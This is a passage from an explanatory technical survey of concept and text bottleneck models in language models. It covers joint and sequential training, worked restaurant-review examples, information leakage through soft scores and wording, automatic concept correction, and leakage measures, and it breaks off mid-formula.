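# Concept bottlenecks and text bottlenecks in large language models

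## What are concept bottlenecks and text bottlenecks, and what does it mean for one to leak?

A concept bottleneck is a layer in a machine learning model that reduces the input to a short list of named properties, such as "good food" or "quiet room", before the model makes its prediction. In a text bottleneck, one model writes a passage of ordinary language, and the next stage receives only that passage. In both designs, a person can read the list or passage to see what a prediction is based on, and edit it to see how that affects the prediction.

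Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the concept bottleneck its present name and form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, working with knee x-rays and photographs of birds. Most later work has also used images. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 papers in *What's in the Bottle?* and found that over 80% dealt only with images. Since 2023, researchers have also built concept and text bottlenecks into large language models or attached them from outside.

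### Tokens, hidden states and the final layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them using the tokens that came before. The vector at a given layer and token is called a hidden state, or activation. After these layers, a final linear layer multiplies the last hidden state by a table of weights to produce one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model converts these scores into probabilities, draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. For a classification task, engineers replace the final linear layer with a smaller one that produces one score per label.

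People can read a model's tokens but not its hidden states. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) attributes this difference to training. Training pushes the model's output towards human-written text, so the tokens should keep roughly the meanings that humans give them. Nothing comparable pushes the hidden states towards language.

### The concept bottleneck model

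The model of Koh and colleagues has two parts. A concept encoder g turns the input x into k numbers, one for each concept. A label predictor f turns those k numbers into the final output, so that the prediction is

ŷ = f(g(x))

and the input can affect the output only by way of the concept scores. Training requires examples with three components: the input, the concepts that people marked as present or absent, and the correct output. The bird data, for instance, consist of 11,788 photographs with 112 yes-or-no attributes (wing colour, beak shape and so on) and 200 species to choose from. For the label predictor most designers pick a single linear layer, because its weights show how much each concept counts. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, insert the concept layer near the top of a language model: a vector for the whole text goes in, concept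 scores come out, and a linear layer turns the scores into a label.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. Under independent training, the concept encoder learns from inputs and true concepts while the label predictor learns separately from true concepts and true labels, and the engineers join the two only afterwards. Sequential training starts with the encoder and then fits the label predictor to the encoder's own scores, mistakes included. Joint training fits both at once by minimising a sum of two errors,

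L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where L_Y measures the error on the final label, L_C the error on each concept, and λ how heavily the concept errors weigh. As λ approaches zero, the result is an ordinary model that ignores the concepts. A very large λ comes close to sequential training.

Joint training is the only method in which the error on the final label flows back into the concept encoder and alters the concept scores to suit the task. This improved accuracy on the birds, where the joint model misclassified 19.9% of photographs, against 24.0% for independent and 24.3% for sequential training. An ordinary network without concepts misclassified 17.5%. On the x-rays, all three versions did about as well as the ordinary network. Independent training also suffers from what *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes as a mismatch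 between training and testing, because the label predictor learns from perfect concepts and then has to work with imperfect ones.

A second design choice is whether to round the concept scores. The encoder usually produces a probability for each concept, say 0.83. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes soft labels, which keep that probability, from hard labels, which a threshold has turned into 0 or 1. Rounding discards the encoder's degree of confidence, and a borderline score sometimes helps to predict the final label.

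The design also lets a person intervene by overwriting a concept score they disagree with, after which the label predictor computes a new output from the corrected list. Koh and colleagues simulated this with the true concept values from their data. Correcting two of the ten clinical features cut the typical error on the knee x-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. When they replaced all ten, the independently trained model responded best, as expected, since its label predictor had learned from true concepts. They also tested a joint model with λ set to 0.01, so that concept errors hardly counted in training. Giving this model the true concepts made its predictions slightly worse, because its scores had drifted away from the concepts they were named after.

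### A worked example

Restaurant reviews are a common test case for concept bottlenecks in text. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses CEBaB, a collection that began with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers labelled each text for food, service, ambiance and noise, and gave it an overall rating of one to five stars.

Suppose a smaller model uses three concepts to predict whether a review is favourable, and its input is this invented review: "The dumplings were superb and I have never had bad service here, but the room was so loud that we gave up talking." The words "bad service" mislead the concept encoder, so it gives "good service" a score of only 0.2. The label predictor multiplies each score by a fixed weight, adds the products and subtracts 3. A total above zero means "favourable".

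| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good food | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Good service | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Quiet room | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Constant | | | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Total | | | −0.5 | 1.9 |
| Predicted label | | | Unfavourable | Favourable |

A reader can see from the scores what went wrong, set "good service" to 1 by hand, and watch the label change. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) gives a real example, in which a customer praised a bakery but warned of a huge queue at lunchtime. The model predicted five stars when "waiting time" was marked as unknown and four stars when it was set to negative.

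### Text bottlenecks

Free text can express things that the designers of a fixed list of concepts did not foresee. Berthon and van der Schaar (2025), in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, use it to describe what a school pupil knows. One language model, the encoder, reads a pupil's past answers and writes a short summary. Another, the decoder, receives only this summary and a new question, and predicts whether the pupil will answer correctly. The summary can record, for example, that a pupil multiplies well but struggles with sixes and sevens, which a single proficiency score for multiplication would hide. A teacher can also intervene by editing the summary before the decoder receives it. A text summary can hold enough information for accurate predictions, at least for simple arithmetic. When Berthon and van der Schaar supplied perfect summaries of simulated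 pupils, GPT-4o predicted the answers with 98% accuracy.

Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, apply a text bottleneck to images. A frozen model, one whose weights no longer change, writes several captions for each image, and a text classifier assigns the label from the captions alone. Some earlier systems that generate explanations give the classifier the image's vectors as well as the text. Those systems have no text bottleneck in the strict sense, because the classifier could assign the label without using the text.

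Terminology in this field varies. The "Text Bottleneck Models" that *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) lists among earlier work are concept bottlenecks, in which a language model scores a text on named concepts and a linear layer makes a prediction from those scores.

Chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, is a looser bottleneck. The original question remains in the model's input, and each layer also draws on vectors from earlier tokens, so the next step receives more than the written reasoning. Still, that reasoning is the only readable point on many of the longest paths through the computation. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose conditions under which such tokens count as an interpretable bottleneck. The model must have started from training on human-understandable material, and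 its developers must not have added new kinds of output beyond that material or retrained the model to treat the tokens as a code for some other sort of data. This standard applies to architectures and training recipes, and it is permissive, since reasoning that has become illegible through later reinforcement learning still meets it.

### Bottlenecks in the prediction path and tools for reading a finished model

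In all the strict cases above, everything that reaches the model's output has to go through the scores or the text. Other methods leave the model as it is and train a separate tool to read it. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that tries to recover a concept from the model's hidden states. Knab and colleagues place concept activation vectors and sparse autoencoders in this group. Concept activation vectors are directions in the hidden states that correspond to a concept, and sparse autoencoders break hidden states up into many features. Natural language autoencoders, which translate a hidden state into text and then rebuild the hidden state from that text, belong here too.

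Unlike a bottleneck, a reading tool does not constrain the model, so deleting the tool would not change any prediction. A probe may show that a hidden state contains information about service without showing that the prediction depends on it. The prediction may also depend on something nobody trained a probe to detect. Koh and colleagues found that probes on their ordinary bird classifier were also less accurate than their bottleneck models, with an average concept error of 9% against 3%. They added that even an accurate probe would not permit interventions, because it is unclear how to change one concept in a hidden state without changing anything else.

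The same is true of a model that predicts concepts and labels side by side from the same hidden states. Its concept scores may be accurate, but overwriting them doesn't change the label.

### Leakage and its four routes

A bottleneck in the prediction path guarantees that all information passes through the scores or the text, but not that a person can read all of it. Leakage is information that passes through the bottleneck and affects the output but isn't part of what the concepts or words mean to a reader. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) defines leakage in concept scores more narrowly, as the information about the label that soft scores supply and hard concepts do not. This definition is well suited to formal measurement. Information can leak by four routes: soft scores, concept embeddings, side channels and wording.

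Soft scores leak information through small differences in their values. Suppose the encoder in the restaurant example scores "good food" at 0.97 when a review names a certain chain and at 0.90 when it does not. A reader would take either score to mean that the food was good, but the label predictor multiplies the 0.07 difference by its weight of 2. This adds 0.14 to the total, enough to change the label of a review near the boundary. With hard scores, both values would be 1 and there would be no difference to use. Joint training encourages such patterns but is not necessary for them. Lockhart and colleagues point to earlier experiments that also found leakage under sequential training, where the final label plays no part in training the encoder. Soft scores still preserve some of the input's structure, and a label predictor can learn to use it. Lockhart and colleagues consider rounding a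 complete fix, though Cagliyan and colleagues note that independent training on hard concepts lowers accuracy significantly.

Concept embeddings widen the channel. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. For every input the model computes one vector c⁺ for the case that the concept is present and another, c⁻, for the case that it is absent, and mixes them according to the probability p that the concept is present:

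ĉ = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

The reader sees p, while the label predictor receives ĉ. To intervene, a person sets p to 1 or 0, which selects just one of the two vectors. Both vectors depend on the input, so the label predictor can still receive different numbers for two reviews with p = 1 for "good food". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues wanted this extra capacity because real lists of concepts tend to be incomplete, and a model restricted to single scores loses accuracy when they are.

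A side channel is a path that runs beside the named concepts, such as a group of unlabelled neurons or a residual term computed directly from the input. Designers add one so that the model can use information the named concepts leave out. If the concepts are food, service and noise, a complaint about a surprise charge on the bill fits none of them, and without a side channel it should not affect the label. But nothing restricts the channel to information the concepts leave out. Koh and colleagues warned that it might also carry information about the named concepts, in which case correcting a concept's score by hand would not correct everything the model computes about that concept.

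A text bottleneck can still leak through its wording. "Superb" and "excellent" mean much the same to a reader, and ten such choices between two words allow 1,024 different combinations. Cagliyan and colleagues describe their caption design as leakage-free by construction, which is true of image features because they never reach the classifier. They also delete class names from the captions, which removes the most obvious shortcut. But the classifier can still learn from any habit of phrasing that correlates with a class, much as a label predictor under sequential training learns from the decimals of a soft score. The pupil summaries are more exposed in one respect, because Berthon and van der Schaar can train the encoder with the decoder's accuracy as part of its reward. As in joint training, success at the final task then shapes what the encoder writes.

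Whether leakage is a fault depends on the purpose of the bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is benign and often necessary, because without it a model with an incomplete list of concepts can be neither accurate nor responsive to corrections. He judges models by the accuracy of their labels and concepts and by whether interventions help. These measures can miss unintended behaviour that an inspector is looking for. If the restaurant model favours one chain, and that preference is encoded in the second decimal of "good food" or in an unlabelled neuron, then every concept can be accurate and corrections can improve the predictions, but an inspector reading the scores will still see no sign of the chain. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that worries about models exploiting such spurious cues are legitimate, but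 he regards them as a problem of neural networks in general and does not try to refute them.

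## How were concept bottlenecks built into text classifiers?

The bird photographs used by Koh and colleagues came with 112 human-labeled attributes. Few text datasets have such labels. An annotator may have to read a whole review to decide whether the customer liked the service, and a list of concepts written in advance can leave out something important. Designs for text therefore differ mainly in where the concepts and their labels come from, which affects how much information about the final label the concept scores contain.

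### A concept layer on top of a pretrained model

In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Cheng and colleagues started from models that had already learned from large amounts of text. They used BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019 that are tiny by today's standards, and an older type of network, the LSTM. Earlier image designs had shrunk an existing layer of the network until it had one neuron per concept. A text model's hidden state has far more dimensions than a list of concepts has entries, and Tan and colleagues expected such shrinking to damage it. They kept the model whole and added a linear layer that converts its hidden state z into concept scores c. A linear label predictor then computes the label y from c alone:

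x → z → c → y

Each concept has three possible values, because a review can praise the food, criticise it or not mention it. The label predictor receives the continuous activation underlying each concept's value, rather than the value itself. To intervene on a concept, Tan and colleagues set its activation to a percentile of its values in the training data: the 5th for "negative", the 50th for "unknown" and the 95th for "positive".

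Tan and colleagues compared independent, sequential and joint training, and joint training performed best on both labels and concepts. They attribute this to activations that are "better aligned with the task labels". This alignment is also how joint training encourages leakage.

Their full framework, C³M, reduces the need for human labels. The team first gave ChatGPT the human-written concepts and asked what else matters in judging a restaurant or a film. This extended the restaurant list from four concepts to ten, adding concepts such as price, location and waiting time. The team dropped suggestions that hardly any review mentioned, such as Wi-Fi. ChatGPT then labeled each review on each concept, after seeing three examples with human labels. These labels were noisy, matching the human ones in 78.7% of cases for restaurant service but only 60.5% for the emotional effect of a film.

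C³M trains on blends of two examples to keep the model from overfitting this noise. It averages the two examples' hidden states, concept labels and final labels, using the same random weight for all three. The first example always counts for at least half. On restaurant reviews with five possible star ratings, an ordinary RoBERTa reached 71.4% accuracy and the bottleneck version reached 71.0%. After the team added more reviews, along with concepts and labels from ChatGPT, the ordinary model reached 73.1%. The bottleneck version fell to 69.9% without blending and rose to 72.9% with it.

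On film reviews, the blended model even outscored the ordinary one, 99.7% to 99.1%, and predicted the concepts with 96% accuracy. But ChatGPT supplied the concept labels for 1,000 of the 1,050 test reviews in the expanded film data, so the 96% mostly measures agreement with ChatGPT. On the film reviews that people had labelled, ChatGPT was right at most 73% of the time on any concept.

### Concept scores from a large language model

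*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes Text Bottleneck Models, which use a large language model instead of a trained concept encoder. The language model proposes the concepts, then assigns each text a category for every concept. A linear layer computes the label from these categories. Ludan and colleagues tested the design on 12 datasets.

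The list of concepts grows in rounds. According to *ClinStructor* (2025), a later paper on clinical notes, each round trains the model on the whole dataset, finds the texts on which it makes the largest errors and extracts more concepts from them. If a classifier kept misclassifying restaurant reviews that complain about surprise charges, the next round might add "transparent pricing".

The final labels help decide which concepts enter the list, but the large model is not trained on them, and they do not alter how it scores a given text. Each score is also a category, which leaves little room for fine differences between texts. Some leakage is still possible, since the model's answer about service may reflect the overall tone of a review as well as what the customer wrote about the staff.

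The main drawback is the cost of querying GPT-4, which needs several queries to score each text, both when engineers build the classifier and whenever someone uses it. Sun and colleagues report that this limited the original work to about 250 texts per dataset. They calculate that labelling 560,000 texts on 476 concepts would take 266,560,000 queries. *Concept Layers* (2025) also criticizes the classifier for depending entirely on GPT-4 and having no concept representation of its own. A reader can see that GPT-4 marked the service as poor, but cannot see why it did so.

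### The five steps of Concept Bottleneck LLMs

Sun and colleagues (ICLR 2025) wanted a design that would scale to hundreds of thousands of texts. The version for classification has five steps.

1. ChatGPT writes a list of concepts for each class separately. For restaurant reviews, the concepts include "Overpriced" and "Generous portion sizes". One query per class is enough, and the combined lists run from 208 to 476 concepts.
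2. A sentence embedding model scores every training text on every concept. Such a model turns a piece of text into a vector, so that texts with related content get similar vectors. The score of text x on concept cⱼ is the dot product of the two vectors, Sⱼ(x) = E(cⱼ) · E(x).
3. A procedure named automatic concept correction changes these scores, using the true label of each text.
4. The language model and a new concept layer train together until the neurons in that layer reproduce the pattern of the corrected scores.
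5. A linear layer learns to predict the label from the neurons. A penalty pushes most of its weights towards zero, so that each label depends on fewer concepts. Negative activations count as zero, because it is unclear whether they would mean that a concept is absent or that its opposite is present.

The second step saves most of the labeling time. Scoring the largest datasets took about 1.6 hours, whereas Llama3-8B, a language model with openly available weights, took up to 8.8 hours to label 1,000 texts. After training, the classifier runs without ChatGPT or the embedding model.

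Sun and colleagues tested it on four datasets. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, and Yelp Polarity contains customer reviews, each labelled positive or negative. AGnews contains news items on four topics, and DBpedia contains encyclopaedia entries in 14 classes. The black box in the comparison is the same RoBERTa model, fine-tuned (trained further) on each dataset without a bottleneck.

| Test accuracy (%) | SST2 | Yelp | AGnews | DBpedia |
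|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned black box | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |
| Concept Bottleneck LLM, corrected scores | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Concept Bottleneck LLM, uncorrected scores | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Rival with concept labels from Llama3-8B | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |

With correction, the bottleneck model performs about as well as the black box. It trails by about half a point on two datasets and is slightly ahead on the other two.

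The rival in the last row is a reimplementation that stands for both Text Bottleneck Models and C³M. Because GPT-4 would have cost too much, Sun and colleagues used Llama3-8B to label the concepts, on only 1,000 samples per dataset. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well the original systems would do with GPT-4's labels or with more data.

It also depends heavily on the correction step. Sun and colleagues write that even their uncorrected model significantly outperforms the rival, but with RoBERTa it is ahead only on AGnews, by less than half a point, and behind on the other three datasets. With GPT-2 as the underlying model, the uncorrected version beat the rival on all four.

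Human raters also evaluated the corrected model and the same rival. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk saw a concept's name next to the texts that most strongly activated its neuron, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the two matched. The corrected model averaged 4.12 and the rival 2.75. The two models tied at 3.47 on SST2, and the gap was widest on DBpedia, at 4.13 against 2.13. In a second task, workers compared explanations of individual predictions and preferred the corrected model's more often than the rival's.

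### What automatic concept correction teaches the neurons

The correction deals with a real weakness of embedding scores. A sentence about terrible service and the concept "good service" share a topic, so their vectors may be close even though the meanings are opposed. Since ChatGPT wrote the concepts class by class, each concept cⱼ has a home class, M(cⱼ). For a text x with true label y, the corrected score is

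Sⱼ(x) if Sⱼ(x) > 0 and M(cⱼ) = y, and 0 otherwise.

This score is the training target for the concept's neuron. If a concept's home class differs from the true label, the target is zero, whatever the text contains.

An invented restaurant review reads, "Wonderful cooking and a lovely room, but far too expensive for what you get." Suppose the embedding model gives it 0.5 for "Amazing flavors", a concept ChatGPT wrote for the positive class, and 0.6 for "Overpriced", a concept written for the negative class. The targets then depend on whether the customer rated the visit as good or bad.

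| Concept | Home class | Embedding score | Target if the label is positive | Target if the label is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazing flavors | Positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Overpriced | Negative | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The customer complains about the price in both cases. But a positive label trains the "Overpriced" neuron to mark the complaint as absent, and a negative label trains the "Amazing flavors" neuron to mark the praise as absent.

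The neuron has to produce its activation from the text alone, without seeing the label. If training minimised the squared error, the best possible activation would be the average target for texts like this one:

P(y = M(cⱼ) | x) · max(Sⱼ(x), 0)

The first factor is the probability that the text belongs to the concept's home class, which is what the classifier itself has to estimate. The second, the embedding score, is about the concept. If a review's text suggests an 80% chance of a positive label and its embedding score for "Overpriced" is 0.6, the "Overpriced" neuron settles near 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If another review has the same embedding score but no praise, and only a 5% chance of a positive label, the neuron settles near 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. The second activation is almost five times the first, although the complaint about the price is equally strong in both reviews. Sun and colleagues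 maximise a similarity measure instead of minimising squared error, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but their targets push the neurons in the same direction.

The claim that the neurons learn the label along with the concept is an inference from the formula; Sun and colleagues do not report it as a finding. They present the correction as a repair of inaccurate scores and take the rise in accuracy, about 3.5 points on average, as a sign that the repair works. The correction adds each text's true label, while ChatGPT supplies only the class each concept belongs to. An earlier description of the method, *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024), nonetheless attributes the improvement to knowledge from ChatGPT.

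If the inference is right, the gain in accuracy does not show that the concept scores have improved. After correction, only concepts belonging to the true class have non-zero targets, so the targets identify the label whatever the concepts are called. Irrelevant phrases would separate the classes just as well, as long as their embedding scores stayed positive. The accuracy figures are sound, because the model has no access to the labels of the test texts. But readers may take a low score for "Overpriced" to mean that the customer did not mind the price.

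The label predictor trains only after the concept layer, as in sequential training, but in this design the final label also influences the concept encoder through the targets.

The harm this does should depend on the dataset. A report on a football match seldom mentions terrorism, so most of the scores the correction deletes for news topics are probably errors. Reviews often mix praise and complaint, so there the correction also deletes correct scores.

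Some of Sun and colleagues' results fit the inference. To show that users can make the model ignore a concept, they switched off the "Overpriced" neuron, and 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these as clearly expressing the idea of being overpriced. It did not classify the other 564 this way, as one would expect if the neuron also responds to negative reviews in general, though it may have missed some complaints about price. One of the film sentences that most strongly activate the "Lack of humor or wit" neuron warns parents about a "wallow in crude humor". The sentence is negative and concerns humour, but does not complain that humour is missing.

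The human raters would not have noticed the problem because they saw only the texts with the highest activations, where the concept is usually present and the label usually matches the class associated with it. Favourable reviews that complain about the price would reveal the problem, since the neuron should be active on them but, by this reasoning, is not. The CEBaB restaurant reviews could be used to test this directly because they have separate human labels for each concept.

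### Bayesian search for concepts

In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) object to similarity scores for a more general reason, which is that soft scores leak information about features other than the concept. If a bird has no grey breast, a person asked whether it has one would answer 0, but a soft score might be 0.2 because the bird has a blue breast or a grey head.

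Hard answers usually cost accuracy, and Feng and colleagues try to make up for this with better concepts. Any list drawn up in advance is likely to miss some, since even "smoking status" has countless variants, such as whether a patient has quit or uses other substances. Their method keeps a short list, often of about five concepts phrased as questions, for example "Does the doctor note describe an elderly patient?" A language model answers the questions for each text, and a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum turned into a probability, predicts the label. The method then revises the list one concept at a time:

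1. It removes one concept from the list.
2. It shows a language model information from a random part of the training data, typically half, and asks for replacements.
3. The language model answers the new questions for the texts.
4. The method compares how well the old and new lists predict the labels of the other half, and decides whether to make the exchange.

With a single candidate, the probability of accepting it is

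α = min{ p(held-out labels | new list) / p(held-out labels | old list), 1 }

where both probabilities come from models that have already learned from the first half. A replacement that makes the held-out labels more probable always gets in. One that makes them half as probable gets in half the time, which keeps the search from settling too early on a mediocre list.

Splitting the data is a compromise. A language model that sees no data proposes many irrelevant concepts, and the search wastes time rejecting them. If the model sees all the data and its proposals are treated as final, the acceptance probability is always 1, so bad proposals cannot be rejected. According to Feng and colleagues, earlier methods that grow the concept list from misclassified examples, such as Text Bottleneck Models, have a related weakness because only a few examples fit into a prompt.

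The search produces many lists, and the final prediction combines the models built on them. The lists also give a measure of uncertainty, since a concept that appears in nearly every list has stronger support than one that appears in only some. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the search concentrates on the lists that best predict the labels as the data grow, even if the language model's suggestions are poor or inconsistent. In their experiments on text, images and tables, the method outperformed other interpretable models and, in some settings, black-box models. Clinicians at a hospital that was revising a prediction model also found the method's concepts easier to interpret and act on.

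As in Text Bottleneck Models, the labels here determine which questions are asked and how much weight each answer gets. They do not change the answers for an individual text, whereas in automatic concept correction they can. The proof concerns the choice of questions and does not guarantee that the language model's answers are accurate.

Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) generate concept labels with a small language model, without human annotators or a large model, and add concepts one at a time based on how important and identifiable they are. *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026) addresses tasks with few labelled examples. Its classifier predicts directly from the similarity between texts and concepts, so it needs no separately trained model.

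### Learning the concepts first and naming them later

In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor reverse the usual order by giving the model no concepts during training. Small modules called adapters, placed at several layers of a language model, turn each token's hidden state into a short vector of concept activations. With RoBERTa, these vectors have 56 dimensions at each of 12 layers. For each token, a gate multiplies each activation by a number between 0 and 1. The model then takes a weighted average of the activations across the text's tokens, and the label predictor receives only these averages. The language model's own layers still pass ordinary hidden states to one another, so the bottleneck applies only to the final prediction.

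The adapters learn from the final labels, with penalties for dimensions that duplicate one another or are all active at once. After training, a program collects the phrases that activate each dimension most strongly, two language models propose names for it, and a third picks one.

The effect on accuracy varies with the task. On AGnews, the best version reached 95.1%, against 94.8% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa and 94.5% for a single run of Sun and colleagues' model. The best version freezes a language model already trained on the task and trains only the adapters and the label predictor. The version that trains everything together reached 94.4%.

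Recognising 28 emotions in online comments was harder. Ranjbar and colleagues measured performance with the macro-F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights all emotions equally, however rare. RoBERTa scored 0.523, the frozen version 0.509 and the version trained together 0.459, with the largest losses on rare emotions. The gap was small for detecting toxic comments, at 0.708 against 0.716 on the main label. When a larger model had to fill in a missing verb from its whole vocabulary, the bottleneck lowered accuracy from 52.7% to 50.8%.

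To check that the predictions depend on the concepts, Ranjbar and colleagues removed the ten dimensions that most supported a label. In the emotion task, this lowered the label's probability by 0.28 on average, while removing ten random dimensions lowered it by 0.001. The test shows that the model uses these dimensions, but not what they mean. The drop was larger, at 0.37, in a control model with the same adapters but no penalties, although that model's concepts duplicated one another more.

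The dimensions can also be used to adjust a model's behavior. To make the toxicity model less sensitive to mentions of identity groups, Ranjbar and colleagues froze the model and trained only a small set of multipliers on the concepts and a slight shift for each label. Swapping one group for another in a comment then changed the toxicity score about half as much as before. The F1 score on the main label fell from 0.708 to 0.698.

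Their comparison on AGnews also provides weak evidence for automatic concept correction. They report a "concept-label purity" of 0.82 for Sun and colleagues' model and between 0.39 and 0.51 for all the others. They do not define the measure, but its name suggests that it captures how closely each concept is tied to a single class. Correction should produce a high value, but writing the concepts class by class would raise purity even without correction.

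Names assigned after training can be wrong. Three automated audits checked 300 names against the phrases and examples behind them, and at least two of the three accepted 65% of the names under a strict standard and 71% under a looser one. One rejected name was "Politics", for a dimension whose evidence came largely from sports reports about injuries and the Champions League. Naming dimensions after training also makes leakage harder to define. When people fix a concept in advance, they can check whether its score contains information beyond that concept. Here the name is a guess about an existing score, so a mismatch may mean that the score carries extra information or that the name is wrong.

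## How can a concept score carry more than the concept it names?

A concept score can identify its concept without a single mistake and still contain information about something else. Suppose a booking site tosses a fair coin for every restaurant review and adds a blank space to the end of the text if the coin lands heads. A model has to predict the coin from one concept, "good food". The coin has nothing to do with the food, but the concept encoder receives the whole text, including the blank space, and produces four different scores:

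| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| The review praises the food | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| The review does not praise the food | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the encoder is right about the food in every review. A label predictor that receives only the rounded scores, 1 and 0, can do no better than guess, so it is right 50% of the time. With the original scores, a label predictor flexible enough to tell the four values apart is right 100% of the time. Even a single linear layer, which can place only one cut-off on the scale, can reach 75%. A reader would take both 0.90 and 0.80 to mean that the review praises the food.

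Information theory gives the size of this leak in bits. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y before anyone learns anything else, and for a fair coin it is one bit. If c is the true concept and ĉ is the encoder's score, the leakage is

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | c, ĉ)

The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains after learning the true concept, and the second is what remains after also learning the score. Knowing about the food does not help predict the coin, so the first term is 1. The score reveals the coin, so the second term is 0 and one bit has leaked. A rounded score only repeats the true concept, so both terms are 1 and the leakage is 0. A less reliable encoder leaks less. If its score matches the coin in only 90% of reviews, the second term is 0.47 and the leakage is 0.53 bits.

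The result depends on where the concept labels c come from. Sun and colleagues' classifier uses automatic concept correction, a step that adjusts concept scores using the true class label, so its training targets already contain information about that label. If those targets were used as c, the calculation would show almost no leakage, even if the score for "Overpriced" depended on whether the customer enjoyed the visit. The calculation can show whether a score misleads readers only if c records what readers understand by the concept's name.

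### Early demonstrations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by making the bottleneck far too narrow. They trained models on the knee x-rays used by Koh and colleagues, with only one of the ten clinical concepts at a time. They compared these models with a label predictor that received the true value of the same concept. If a score contained only its concept, it should not be much more useful for predicting the label than the true value.

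Under joint training, models that used a single concept score had lower errors than the true value of that concept gave. The typical error of the ten one-concept models was between 0.44 and 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the true values. For the tenth concept, the error was 0.44 with the score and 0.80 with the true value. A joint model with all ten concepts reached 0.42, so a single score worked almost as well as all ten. Sequential training gave errors of 0.56 to 0.76, much closer to those from the true values. Margeloiu and colleagues attribute this to sequential training not rewarding the encoder for learning the label.

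Both methods did poorly on a second test. Using the bird photographs, Margeloiu and colleagues measured how strongly each concept influenced the predictions, and compared the results with those for a label predictor that received the true concepts. Sequential training scored 0.47 and joint training 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. They concluded that the models use predicted concepts as proxies for information about the label, rather than as intended.

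Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed more directly that sequential training leaks information. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts were then false for every image, so their true values could not help with the task. Yet a label predictor that received the encoder's probabilities for these concepts was right on 69% of test images. Because the two labels were equally common, the scores must have carried at least 0.11 bits of information about the label.

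The encoder was trained without the odd-or-even labels, but its probability for "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. This distance varies by digit, so the score preserves part of the layout of the data. Mahinpei and colleagues found that an image's position along the single direction of greatest variation was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy, and that this position had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is a four" score. Meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries leaked in the same way, and adding more of them increased the leakage. A useful concept score is therefore poor evidence that the concept matters. For example, if a model's probability of "increased tremors" helps to predict Parkinson's disease, this does not establish that tremors and the disease are associated in the data.

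Missing concepts made the problem worse. In another experiment, the label depended on three independent properties, but the model had concepts for only two. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A jointly trained bottleneck model with the same two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing property, with an AUC of about 0.75.

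Mahinpei and colleagues then tried two repairs. They added an unlabelled neuron to capture the missing property, but it did not do so reliably, and the named scores stayed mixed. They also tried removing correlations between concepts during training. This failed because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still contain a lot of information about each other, and because each concept's full representation contained more information than the single number used to check its purity.

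### Measuring leakage about the label and between concepts

Real models have many concepts, and a score can contain extra information about the label, about the other concepts, or about both. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define a measure for each. The concepts-task leakage score for concept i compares what the encoder's score reveals about the label with what the true concept reveals:

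CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

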